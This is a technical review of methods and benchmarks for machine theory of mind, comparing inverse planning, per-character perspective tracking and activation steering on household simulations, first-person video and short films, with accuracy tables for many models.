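| Model | Direct answer | Extended reasoning | With AutoToM | After MindZero training |
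|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.8% | – | 51.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | – | 54.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 45.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% | 54.0% | 67.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 73.5% | 76.5% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | – | 80.2% | – |

A model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-5.2 with AutoToM. Zhang, Lu and colleagues estimate that the 3-billion-parameter model needed 4.4 trillion operations per question, compared with 390 trillion for AutoToM with Qwen3-235B, which scored ten points lower.

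The comparison favours MindZero in one respect. MindZero trained on 4,866 two-option examples made to resemble the test's format, though without correct answers, while MMToM-QA's own training set has no example questions. Each goal example pairs an object the person has seen with one she hasn't. In at least two of the test's four types of goal question, the right answer is always the object she hasn't seen, because she left the other one behind. The model may have learned that people who are searching generally want something they haven't seen yet, or merely to choose the unseen object when given two such options.

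A second experiment makes it less likely that the narrower explanation is complete. A helper controlled by a model watches someone do a chore, such as setting the table, and joins in. There are no answer options, so the model has to generate the person's possible goals and revise them as the chore goes on. The person took 19.1% longer alone than with a helper controlled by a separately trained Qwen3-4B. The figure was 2.3% for the untrained model and 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed the entropy term from the reward, it dropped to 5.2%, presumably because the helper settled on one guess too early.

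Twelve students also controlled the main character in four of these chores. The speed-up was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. With only four chores, and MindZero's speed-ups ranging from 8% to 38%, the experiment can't show which helper is better.

### Do newer models still need it?

Inverse planning helps strong models less than it helped GPT-4o. AutoToM raised GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA by 31.5 points, but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 13.0 and GPT-5.2's by only 11.5. It beat GPT-5.2's own extended reasoning by only three points, a difference that could be due to chance with 600 questions.

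With direct prompting, GPT-5.4 scored 85.45% on MuMA-ToM in Liao and colleagues' experiment, four points more than AutoToM with GPT-4o. This comparison is only rough because the two experiments differed in more than the model. Still, a 2026 model can evidently do in one step much of what a 2024 model needed 35 requests to do.

The approach is still useful. GPT-5.4 got half of the goal questions in MMToM-QA wrong, and asking what a person would have done if she had wanted the other object matters most for these questions. For example, a woman who wanted the chips would have taken them, and a program that works this out can correct a model that doesn't. Small models also gain the most from the method, and they are the ones a home robot could run without sending video of the household to a company's servers.

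### What inverse planning can't fix

A wrong record of events leads to a wrong inference, as when Gemini reported that Michael had taken wine he never touched. Because the method multiplies likelihoods, one such mistake can outweigh a lot of good evidence. Suppose a character does three things, each twice as likely from a helper as from a hinderer. Together they favour helping by eight to one. If the program then misreads a fourth action as one that is 20 times as likely from a hinderer, the combined evidence favours hindering by 20 to eight.

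The published scores are weak evidence about this risk. BIP-ALM used the simulator's true outlines of objects on MMToM-QA, and AutoToM and MindZero worked from text that already combined the video with the written description. Of the four programs, only LIMP interpreted the raw video itself in the tests by Shi and colleagues, Jin and colleagues and the two later teams, and it did so on MuMA-ToM.

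The method also can't find an explanation that nobody has proposed. BIP-ALM and LIMP take their hypotheses from the answer options and calculate probabilities only relative to those options. If the observer in the example about Jessica had never considered that she might be acting independently, the same evidence would have made hindering 92% likely instead of 71%. LIMP couldn't infer that Sarah wanted the book on the coffee table for herself, whatever the evidence, because that isn't among the options.

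A program that generates its own hypotheses has different problems. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, or fails to notice that a mental state is relevant. In MindZero's training, the plausibility term is meant to stop a model from raising its reward by proposing that the person wants every object in the home, a goal that fits almost any action.

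Inverse planning may also do better on these tests than in real homes, because the characters act according to a planner, which makes the assumption that they pursue their goals rationally true by design. In MMToM-QA, even the answer key comes from a kind of inverse planning, in which the "ideal observer" program tests each hypothesis against the planner. Real people forget what they were looking for, open cupboards out of habit and change their minds halfway across the room. A program built on the assumption that every action serves a goal could infer far too much from such behaviour.

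Finally, the accuracy of the likelihoods depends on how well the program tracks what each person knew. If a language model fails to separate the information it was given from what Jessica knew, it will misestimate how likely she was to say what she said, and Bayes' rule will carry the error through to the answer. Liao and colleagues' PIP-ToM is designed to prevent this by adding a separate record of what each character has seen and heard to the same kind of inference.

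## Does keeping a record of who saw and heard what help?

A record of who saw and heard each event helps GPT-4o a lot, at least when it works from text. With PIP-ToM, GPT-4o scored 92.56% on MuMA-ToM and 95.00% on MMToM-QA, its best results in Liao and colleagues' comparison. But much of the gain comes from PIP-ToM's rules for using the record, which closely fit these tests.

The method is to list the events in order, mark which characters saw or heard each one, and answer questions about a character using only the events they saw or heard. Suppose Mary and Michael are in the kitchen, and the following happens.

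| Event | Mary's list | Michael's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mary puts a carrot in the fridge | She put the carrot in the fridge | Mary put the carrot in the fridge |
| 2. Michael goes to the living room | Michael left | He left |
| 3. Mary moves the carrot to the microwave | She moved the carrot to the microwave | (nothing) |
| 4. Mary joins Michael, who asks where the carrot is | Michael asked where it is | He asked where it is |
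| 5. Mary replies that it is in the fridge | She said it is in the fridge | Mary said it is in the fridge |
| 6. Michael opens the fridge and finds no carrot | (nothing) | There is no carrot in the fridge |

Before Michael opens the fridge, everything on his list indicates that the carrot is inside. A solver that used the full sequence of events might answer "the microwave", which would be perspective leakage. Mary's list includes moving the carrot, so she knew her reply was false. Her list doesn't include event 6, so she has no evidence yet that Michael has found out.

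Event 5 is on both lists as a statement by Mary, because a program that stored what she said as a fact could mistake her lie for help.

### SimToM: cutting the story down

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed the simplest version, SimToM, which uses two prompts. The first asks a language model which events in a story a character knows about. The second gives the model only those events and asks the question. If the question is about Michael's belief, the model should no longer see event 3 when it answers.

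This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions from 67% to 81% on ToMi and from 41% to 71% on BigToM, both text tests. Combining both steps in one prompt gave only 59% and 51%, respectively. When people wrote the filtered stories, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both tests, so it could usually answer correctly once someone else had worked out what the character knew.

SimToM did much worse on MuMA-ToM. Shi and colleagues gave it the test's text and Gemini 1.5 Pro's description of the video, and used GPT-4o to answer the questions. It scored 47.6%, three points below GPT-4o working directly from video frames. The description contained many errors, which probably explains part of the result.

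Filtering can also remove evidence that the model needs. In the magazine scene, only Kevin's search shows that the cabinet holds no magazine, so a model that reads only the events Jessica saw or heard can't tell whether she sent him to the right place.

SimToM shows a similar limit on MMToM-QA. Liao and colleagues list it with GPT-4o at 75.67% on belief questions, 20 points above direct prompting, but at 26.33% on goal questions, six points below direct prompting.

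### PDDL-Mind: checking every step

The method in *PDDL-MIND* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole story and adds a record of what each person has seen and heard. Its records helped GPT-4o and Claude with goal questions such as the one about Mary and the chips. PDDL stands for Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for specifying what actions are possible and what each one changes.

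The researchers wrote a short file that defines seven actions, including moving, opening, grabbing and telling. Most have preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and all have effects. For example, a person must be in the same place as a container to open it. Afterwards, the container is open and the person has seen everything inside. To grab an object, a person must be where it is and not already holding it. Afterwards, the person is holding the object and it is no longer where it was.

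The program answers a question in four steps:

1. A language model converts the description of the home into a formal starting state.
2. The model converts the story into a list of formal actions.
3. An ordinary program works through the list. If an action's preconditions hold, it applies the effects. Otherwise, it skips the action.
4. The model receives the story, the checked actions, and a list of what each person has seen and heard after each one. It then reasons step by step to an answer.

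In the carrot scene, the record would show after event 3 that Mary has seen the carrot in the microwave and Michael hasn't. After event 5, it would show that Michael has heard Mary's statement, but it wouldn't mark the statement as true.

| Model | MMToM-QA, step by step | MMToM-QA, PDDL-Mind | MuMA-ToM, step by step | MuMA-ToM, PDDL-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 54.2% | 74.5% | 58.9% | 77.3% |
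| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 88.3% | 41.8% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 88.6% |

Liao and colleagues report that PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o scores 88.35% on MMToM-QA and 88.00% on MuMA-ToM, averaged across question types. The gains in the table are approximate because the step-by-step percentages are more consistent with samples of about 350 MMToM-QA questions and 280 MuMA-ToM questions than with the full tests. The gains are still far too large to be due to chance. PDDL-Mind needs three language model requests per question, about a tenth as many as AutoToM.

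The biggest change was on social goals, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 92.0%. No other method in Liao and colleagues' comparison scored as high on these questions.

Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the checked action lists and found 36 fully correct. The check can catch some false entries. If a description wrongly had Michael taking wine from the bathroom cabinet, the program would skip that action, provided its record placed the wine somewhere else. But MuMA-ToM has no inventory of the home, so a program working from the clips might not have the wine's location. PDDL-Mind takes only text as input, so its results don't show how well the check would handle errors from video.

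### PIP-ToM: what can the evidence support?

Liao and colleagues' PIP-ToM also gives each character a separate store of evidence. An event enters a character's store if she saw it, heard it or did it herself. Each entry records its source, so the program can distinguish "Michael saw the carrot in the fridge" from "Mary told Michael that the carrot was in the fridge".

PIP-ToM also checks whether the source is suitable and whether the event is relevant to the mental state in question, because access alone doesn't make an event useful. For example, Mary's reply is good evidence of what she said and perhaps of what she intended, but poor evidence of where the carrot is.

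To make these checks, the program first converts each answer option into a structured claim that specifies the kind of mental state, whose it is, what it is about, and whether the question asks for the most or least likely option. It then looks for four kinds of evidence: what people perceived, what they did, what they said, and what one person could know about another's mind.

It uses this evidence to adjust the scores from an inverse-planning program like AutoToM:

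adjusted score = min(1, original score × factor 1 × factor 2 × …)

A factor above 1 means the evidence supports the claim, and a factor below 1 means the evidence contradicts it. Missing or unclear evidence gets a factor of 1 and changes nothing. For example, if Mark has never looked in the microwave, his store neither supports nor contradicts the claim that he thinks there is salmon inside.

Suppose GPT-4o considers Mary's reply more natural for a helper, and gives it a score of 0.6 if she is helping and 0.4 if she is hindering. Her store shows that she moved the carrot to the microwave, so her reply contradicts what she knew. The factors for the effect of a statement can be 0.01, 0.08, 1.00 or 1.08. If the program applies 0.08 to helping and 1.08 to hindering, the scores become

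helping: 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048

hindering: 0.4 × 1.08 = 0.432

Hindering now accounts for 90% of the total. GPT-4o favoured the wrong answer, and the factors corrected it.

| Model | MuMA-ToM, direct | MuMA-ToM, PIP-ToM | MMToM-QA, direct | MMToM-QA, PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.55% | 92.56% | 44.00% | 95.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.45% | 94.56% | 73.84% | 95.50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.33% | 85.11% | 58.17% | 84.17% |
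| InternVL3.5-8B | 47.78% | 83.89% | 35.00% | 87.33% |

With direct prompting, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by 22 points on MuMA-ToM and 30 on MMToM-QA. With PIP-ToM, its lead shrank to two points on the first and half a point on the second. The program evidently makes up for much of the difference between the two models.

### How much does the record itself add?

Liao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with two reduced versions of PIP-ToM. One matched evidence from the complete event trace instead of each character's store. The other left out the structured claims and the factors.

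| Questions | Full PIP-ToM | Without separate stores | Without evidence matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuMA-ToM, belief | 96.67% | 96.00% | 86.83% |
| MuMA-ToM, social goal | 84.33% | 84.67% | 67.67% |
| MuMA-ToM, belief of goal | 96.67% | 87.67% | 86.33% |
| MMToM-QA, belief | 99.67% | 97.67% | 96.67% |
| MMToM-QA, goal | 90.33% | 76.00% | 70.50% |

The separate stores made little difference to the belief scores. Most belief questions in these tests depend on what a person does or says, and few depend on an event the person missed. In Liao and colleagues' controlled experiment, where the answers depended on who saw an object move, the stores raised accuracy on unseen moves from 22% to 99%. The stores also help a weaker model more. With Qwen3-VL-8B, PIP-ToM answered 94% of MMToM-QA's false-belief questions correctly with the stores and 67% without them.

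On social goals, the stores made no measurable difference, while evidence matching added almost 17 points. This makes sense because the question already states that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet. The solver has to relate her words to that knowledge and to their effect on Kevin.

Without evidence matching, PIP-ToM's averages (80.28% on MuMA-ToM and 83.59% on MMToM-QA) were close to AutoToM's in the same comparison (81.44% and 83.00%). PIP-ToM uses the stores mainly to calculate the factors, so removing the factors also removes most of the stores' influence on the answer. The result therefore doesn't show whether the stores help on their own.

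### Is the trouble in tracking or in reasoning?

Yi and colleagues conclude that language models can reason about beliefs but are bad at keeping track of events. Shi and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict this, because GPT-4o scored only 53.2% on MuMA-ToM even when it was given an accurate account of what people did. The two experiments gave GPT-4o different information, as the following MuMA-ToM scores show.

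| What GPT-4o received | Reported by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with step-by-step reasoning | Yi and colleagues | 41.8% |
| True actions in place of the video | Shi and colleagues | 53.2% |
| LIMP's merged record, without inverse planning | Shi and colleagues | 55.3% |
| Event trace | Liao and colleagues | 63.55% |
| Formal actions, without the running lists | Yi and colleagues | 79.6% |
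| Formal actions, with lists of what each person had seen and heard | Yi and colleagues | 88.8% |

Even with a correct list of people's actions, the model still has to work out where the objects are and what each person knows. Shi and colleagues' result therefore can't separate poor tracking from poor reasoning, and both teams' results can be right.

However, the fifth row doesn't fit well with Yi and colleagues' explanation. There, GPT-4o had to keep track of what everyone knew without the running lists, and it still scored 79.6%. The lists added only nine points, so something else must explain most of the improvement over the 53.2% it scored with the true actions. Formal actions may be easier to follow than ordinary sentences. The prompts also differed. Yi and colleagues' prompt names the possible actions and has a slot for notes, but the published template doesn't show what the notes contain.

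Better inference also helps without such a record, as LIMP's score of 76.6% shows. Reasoning remains a problem even when the record is good. Yi and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of PDDL-Mind's remaining errors to reasoning, and estimate that perfect tracking would lower its error rate only from about 12% to 8%.

The disagreement is partly about terms. Yi and colleagues count "Mary has seen the carrot in the microwave" as part of the state of the world, while Wilf and colleagues consider working out what a character knows to be the first step of theory of mind. Once a program has placed the record of what Mary saw next to her claim that the carrot is in the fridge, the model has little left to infer.

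How much such a record helps also depends on the model. In Yin, Guo and colleagues' text experiment, telling the models what each person had learned removed most of Claude Opus 5.5's errors but only about a fifth of Qwen3.5-4B's. A similar experiment on MuMA-ToM could give one model the true actions, then the objects' locations, and finally what each person had seen and heard, without otherwise changing the prompt.

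### Do the programs fit the tests too closely?

In the AutoToM paper, Zhang and colleagues objected that most earlier prompting and tracking methods relied on designs for particular domains. The objection also applies to the more recent PDDL-Mind and PIP-ToM.

A short list of actions can cover most of what happens in MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. Yi and colleagues found that 17 of the 24 verbs in MMToM-QA's stories amount to one of three formal actions, and that a program can safely ignore the other seven. MuMA-ToM has more varied scenes, but its characters only help, hinder or act independently.

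PIP-ToM uses separate rules for each family of questions and factor ranges set by hand. Some rules depend on how a particular test works. For example, the prompt for beliefs about other people's beliefs includes the rule that a character can observe everything in their location, "including objects inside containers". This presumably suits the stories in Hi-ToM, but it would be wrong in MMToM-QA, where closed containers hide their contents.

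Liao and colleagues also had PIP-ToM answer from its evidence-matching scores alone whenever those scores were available. This covered 290 of MMToM-QA's 300 belief questions and 199 of MuMA-ToM's, and every answer was correct. Liao and colleagues rightly treat this as a success for evidence matching, but it also means that fixed rules can answer most of these questions. Matching alone did worse on belief-of-goal questions, scoring 76.00% compared with 96.67% for the full program.

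Liao and colleagues used the correct answers only for scoring and didn't adjust the factors to individual questions. When they made all the factors weaker or stronger by raising them to the power of 0.75 or 1.25, GPT-5.4's average on either test changed by at most two points, so the exact strengths matter little. This doesn't test the rules that decide whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because raising a factor to a power never turns supporting evidence into contradicting evidence, or the reverse.

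Yi and colleagues excluded the examples they had used to design PDDL-Mind. They also had GPT-4o write its own file of actions after seeing one example from each test. With this file, it scored 74.9% on MMToM-QA and 78.9% on MuMA-ToM, 10 to 13 points lower than with the researchers' file. The method therefore doesn't depend entirely on a handmade file. But Yi and colleagues suspect that one example was enough because the questions in each test share so much structure, a regularity that critics object to. They warn that their gains may come from a good match with the predefined actions rather than a general improvement in theory of mind.

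### Results on other kinds of scene

Both programs also did well on text tests with different stories. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, so the participants miss different parts. PDDL-Mind raised GPT-4o's score on it from 45.3% to 78.5%. Yi and colleagues list higher scores for ThoughtTracing (87.4%), a method that generates and weighs hypotheses about a person's thoughts, and for people (91.7%). On a subset of Hi-ToM, PIP-ToM scored 95.00% with GPT-4o, compared with 50.00% for direct prompting.

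These results show that the approach works beyond household searches, but they don't test it on unfamiliar material, because PDDL-Mind's file already includes rules for conversations and PIP-ToM has rules for nested beliefs. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of mental state may require new rules and factors. They also haven't verified how well PIP-ToM handles errors in perception, longer interactions or more people.

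Yi and colleagues suggest two ways to make tests harder for programs like theirs. One is to use the same word for different actions. For example, "move" can mean changing an object's location in a home or changing a player's strategic position in chess. The other is to require knowledge that nobody could list in advance. To understand why someone is hiding, for instance, a program may need to work out whom they are hiding from and why they don't want that person to find them.

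Wilf and colleagues had a related problem with SimToM on 30 questions from CosmosQA, a test based on real-world writing. One question was why a blogger's romantic interest hadn't answered a message. The text didn't list what that person knew, so SimToM had nothing to filter. GPT-3.5 instead inferred from a passing mention of studying that the person might have been busy with schoolwork. This led to the right answer, but on another question the model invented the whole premise.

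## Do the findings hold for footage of real people?

The findings hold only in part for footage of real people. Models still score well below people on first-person video and short films, and beliefs are among the hardest things for them to infer. But on first-person video they are good at inferring goals, the reverse of recent results on MMToM-QA. Scores on real footage are also harder to interpret, because nobody can check what a filmed person was thinking.

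### Real decisions in a simulated home

Jin and colleagues' extra test set for MMToM-QA is the smallest step away from simulated behaviour. Its 40 videos are still simulated, but three people controlled the character and decided where to look next. The researchers assigned the goals, so they knew what each player was looking for.

GPT-4V and BIP-ALM, the researchers' inverse-planning program, scored about as well overall as they did on the main test, but scores on some question types changed much more.

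| Question type | GPT-4V, main test | GPT-4V, human-controlled | BIP-ALM, main test | BIP-ALM, human-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 94.0% | 93.4% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| 1.2 False belief | 13.0% | 36.8% | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | 59.0% | 28.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| 2.1 Left one object, heading for another | 56.0% | 33.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% |
| 2.2 Stated belief | 26.7% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 86.7% |
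| 2.3 Opened, closed, took nothing | 4.0% | 13.3% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
| 2.4 Future path | 52.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

GPT-4V still got nearly all the true-belief questions right and most of the false-belief questions wrong, so it still failed to distinguish beliefs from facts. Its belief-tracking score halved, while its score on questions that state a belief nearly tripled. The percentages imply only 15 to 25 questions per type, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They may come from the habits of particular players, since there were only three. Jin and colleagues report no human score for this set, so it is unclear whether its questions are harder.

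### Daily life through a wearable camera

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses footage from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. In the clips, people iron shirts, assemble computers and paint playground equipment. Each clip stops at a chosen moment, and the solver picks the camera wearer's goal, belief or next actions. The 351 goal questions have three options each, and the 334 belief questions and 354 action questions have four.

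One answer option in a belief question might be that a woman repairing a lawn mower thinks the oil is low. If she has already checked the oil tank, she probably doesn't think so. As with Charles and the fridge, the evidence comes from earlier in the video.

The model receives either sampled frames or a list of short narrations that people wrote to describe each action. It gets no transcript of speech. Four people at Meta who knew nothing about the project answered 225 of the questions from short extracts.

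| Solver | What it received | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Last 30 seconds of video | 88% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 20 frames from the last 30 seconds | 87% | 53% | 44% |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | The final moment of video | 83% | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 frames from the whole clip | 86.0% | 46.7% | 40.1% |
| Random guessing | Nothing | 33% | 25% | 25% |

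Liu and colleagues read the percentages in the first three rows off Li and colleagues' charts, so those figures are approximate. They also tested newer models on the whole clip. Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.3% on beliefs and 55.6% on next actions, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 51.3% and 44.4%. Both models scored about 20 points below people on beliefs.

Models match people on goals in EgoToM, whereas GPT-5.4 got half of MMToM-QA's goal questions wrong and almost all its belief questions right. The same words describe different tasks in the two tests. A goal in EgoToM is broad, such as finishing painting some playground equipment, and a few frames can be enough to recognise it. MMToM-QA's goal questions require working out which of two objects a person wants, based on where she searches and what she leaves behind.

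In EgoToM's belief questions, the wrong options are meant to fit the person's true goal, so recognising the activity isn't enough to rule them out. The beliefs are about objects or task progress and need not be false. EgoToM therefore provides little evidence about whether models can separate what someone believes from what is true, which MMToM-QA's false-belief questions test.

### Frames or narrations?

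Li and colleagues compared frames with narrations but did not give a model both. These are GPT-4-Turbo's scores, again read off the charts:

| Part of the clip | Frames: goal / belief / actions | Narrations: goal / belief / actions |
|---|---|---|
| Final moment | 78% / 50% / 41% | 60% / 34% / 32% |
| Last 5 seconds | 85% / 51% / 47% | 68% / 44% / 36% |
| Last 30 seconds | 87% / 53% / 44% | 82% / 48% / 45% |
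| Whole clip | 83% / 45% / 42% | 85% / 47% / 44% |

The frames helped more when the extract was short. In one clip, the camera wearer reaches for a pair of scissors just before the question, but the narrations don't mention it. Over the whole clip, frames and narrations were about equally useful, but the same 20 frames were then spread over up to four and a half minutes, as much as about 14 seconds apart.

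With at least five seconds of context, GPT-4-Turbo's belief score stayed between 44% and 53% whichever input it received. GPT-4o's result on MuMA-ToM was similar: replacing the video with the true actions barely helped. Poor vision is probably not the main problem in either case, although a narration leaves out much of what a person would see.

The wording of the questions reveals little about the answers. VideoLLaMA2-7B scored 32%, 28% and 21% without video or narrations, which is close to chance. Li and colleagues had removed questions that GPT-4-Turbo or a large Llama model could usually answer without context.

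### Short films with dialogue

Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *MoMentS*, tested models on drama, using 2,335 four-option questions about 168 short films. The questions cover emotions, intentions, desires, beliefs, knowledge, what characters can perceive, and non-literal speech such as sarcasm and deception. In one film, a young man asks another if he likes his work, and the model has to recognise the sarcasm.

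Films include the faces and voices that the household tests lack, but actors are performing those expressions and tones of voice for an audience.

The solver sees either a short clip, averaging 42 seconds, or the whole film up to that point, averaging about six and a half minutes, with the speech as sound or as an automatic transcript. Three people who watched the longer version with sound averaged 86.3% on a sample of 100 questions. The best model in the original experiments, LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 67.7% on the full test with the short clips and transcripts, and 66.0% with the longer version.

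Beliefs and perception were the hardest categories for the smaller models. One perception question is about why a woman doesn't protect herself from a man. He came up behind her, so she didn't see him. A model that detects him but doesn't track what she can see may miss this. That error would be perspective leakage, though Villa-Cueva and colleagues don't classify the errors this way.

*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for several newer models. With direct prompting, GPT-4o scored 70.68%, Gemini 3 Flash 64.80% and GPT-5.2 62.95%. The set-up must differ from the original one, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.0% in this experiment and at most 44.3% in Villa-Cueva and colleagues'. But the newer models trailed GPT-4o within the same experiment, so the large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on the written household scenes does not appear here,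 at least up to GPT-5.2. Even newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by 2.6 points and raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. Park and colleagues had more success with a prompt that makes the model first describe what is visible, then work out the situation, then apply social conventions. This prompt raised GPT-4o's score to about 72.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's to about 71.3%, still some 14 points below people's, but it did not improve GPT-5.2's score.

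### Are the words enough?

The transcripts in MoMentS contain most of the information that models can use, but much less than people can use. The table shows accuracy on the short clips.

| Model | Question only | Transcript | Transcript and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 40.1% | 45.6% | 52.0% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | – | 52.2% | 61.5% |
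| LLaVA-Video-72B | – | 62.1% | 67.7% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the smaller models can pick up some clues from the answer options alone. The problem was worse in a first pilot, where they scored 55% to 61% without any context. For the final test, Villa-Cueva and colleagues had a language model try each question six times without the film and flagged the wrong options as too easy if it answered correctly at least five times.

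Adding video to the transcript raised the scores of all nine models tested on the short clips, by about six points on average. On MMToM-QA in 2024, by contrast, GPT-4V gained nothing overall from having both inputs. But the models made little special use of faces. The average gain was 6.5 points on questions that annotators had marked as depending on facial expressions or gaze, hardly more than on the whole test, and 7.9 points on those marked for body language.

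Some of the gain from video may come from models reading subtitles. Among the models that take only video and text, video added about nine points on films in other languages and six on films in English. Villa-Cueva and colleagues suggest this is because most of the foreign-language films have subtitles in the picture. There are only 24 such films, so the difference is uncertain.

Sound helped no more than a transcript. Three of the models accept both, and replacing the transcript with the soundtrack changed their scores by less than two points when they also had the video. This is surprising, because a transcript loses tone of voice and these transcripts were poor. On a sample of films, the speech-recognition software got about one word in five wrong, and it missed or misattributed 36% of the speech. In a scene like Kevin and Jessica's, swapping the speakers would make it impossible to work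 out who lied. The household tests avoid this by naming the speaker of every line.

Stronger models can combine sound and pictures, at least on other kinds of question. In *MMOU* (2026), a general test of understanding real-world videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.1% with sound alone, 39.9% with video alone and 57.5% with both. Qwen3-Omni, a smaller open model, scored about 36% in all three conditions. These results don't show whether Gemini would also use tone of voice to judge what someone believes or intends.

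Villa-Cueva and colleagues didn't test people on transcripts alone, so it is unclear how far the words would take a careful reader.

### Pushing a model towards the video

If models give too little weight to the video, increasing its influence should help. Liu and colleagues' method, VisionToM, does this by adjusting a model's internal activity while it answers. In one of their examples, the video showed the camera wearer painting playground equipment, but the question called this person "the photographer". LLaVA-Next-Video answered that the person's goal was to become a professional photographer. With VisionToM, it answered that the goal was to finish the painting.

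The two adjustments apply to attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much each token draws on other tokens. Simple classifiers first find the heads that respond most differently to normal and altered videos, or to correct and wrong answers. The *visual direction* is the average difference in activity between the two kinds of video. Small neural networks learn the *reasoning direction*, which leads from a wrong answer towards the correct one. In simplified form, the adjustment is

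new activity = usual activity + α × (visual direction + reasoning direction)

where α sets the strength. The rest of the model stays unchanged. Liu and colleagues computed the directions from 30% of EgoToM's questions and tested the models on the other 70%, using frames from the whole clip.

| Model | Version | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | Unchanged | 61.5% | 38.9% | 24.0% |
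| | Visual direction only | 73.2% | 39.2% | 25.3% |
| | Reasoning direction only | 72.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% |
| | Both | 74.5% | 45.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Unchanged | 87.0% | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| | Visual direction only | 89.8% | 45.3% | 40.3% |
| | Reasoning direction only | 89.0% | 50.9% | 49.2% |
| | Both | 91.5% | 59.8% | 57.3% |

The visual direction alone raised LLaVA-Next-Video's goal score by almost 12 points but had almost no effect on its belief score. Neglect of the video may therefore explain many of the model's mistakes about goals, but can't fully explain its mistakes about beliefs. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern on beliefs, gaining nothing from the visual direction and five points from the reasoning direction.

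Together, the two directions raised the large Qwen model's belief score by 16 points, compared with two and seven points separately. Better use of the video seems to have helped more once the reasoning improved, as one would expect if a correct answer requires both. The evaluation had about 234 belief questions, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

The direction of the change matters. Adding a random direction had little effect, and reversing the adjustment cut LLaVA-Next-Video's belief score to 20.6%.

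But the reasoning direction comes from correct and wrong answers to questions in the same test, which gives the adjusted model practice that the unchanged models didn't have. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both sets of answers, but it was given what happened next only for the correct ones. The direction could therefore reflect differences in how the options are written as well as better reasoning about people. Testing the adjusted model without the video would show how much of the gain depends on the footage.

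Liu and colleagues also applied the directions from EgoToM to MMToM-QA with the text removed. The smaller Qwen model's belief score rose from 47.0% to 64.3%. This suggests that the model had learned something more general, but the gain could also come from a shift towards answering that the person thinks the object is in the container, since always giving that answer would score 66.7% on those questions. When they computed new directions from MMToM-QA's training data, the model's overall score rose from 38.2% to 66.3%, close to the 68.9% that people achieve from the video alone.

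### Does the viewpoint matter?

The wearable camera in EgoToM points roughly where the wearer is facing but doesn't show the wearer's face. Films and household simulations show people from the outside. *SoMi-ToM*, the Minecraft test, includes both viewpoints. People did about equally well on each, scoring 90.0% in the first person and 93.3% in the third. GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning, scored 59.5% in the first person and 82.9% in the third.

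The two parts differ in their questions as well as their viewpoint, so the viewpoint may not be the cause of GPT-4o's 23-point gap. In the first-person part, the model plays one of the characters and has to identify what materials someone holds, which involves keeping count as characters collect and use them. It gets a few still images and a log of dialogue and game messages. In the third-person part, it sees the entire episode and has to identify what the group was making or who did what.

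A more informative comparison is within the first-person part, where GPT-4o scored 70.3% on what its own character held and 54.1% on what others held, while people scored 91.9% and 89.0%. In one error that *SoMi-ToM* describes, a character says he will collect three logs and finds only two, but the model still counts three. As in some of the household scenes, the model relies on what someone said even though later evidence contradicts it.

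### Who decides what a filmed person believed?

In MuMA-ToM, the researchers set Jessica's belief and social goal before she speaks, so they know the correct answer, but for real footage someone has to infer it.

For EgoToM, GPT-4-Turbo inferred the belief behind the wearer's next actions from narrations of the whole clip, including what happened after the chosen moment. Li and colleagues then checked the questions by hand, but nobody asked the camera wearers what they had believed. In an example from the prompt, someone picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle. The stated belief is that the thread was too thick for the needle's eye, but the person may instead have noticed that the end was frayed.

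Li and colleagues acknowledge that a camera wearer can reasonably hold several beliefs at once, and that dividing answers into true and false can be too rigid. This makes the human score of about 72% hard to interpret. Some wrong answers may be mistakes about the camera wearer, and others may be reasonable inferences that her next actions did not support. Li and colleagues suggest also comparing a model's choices with the range of answers people give.

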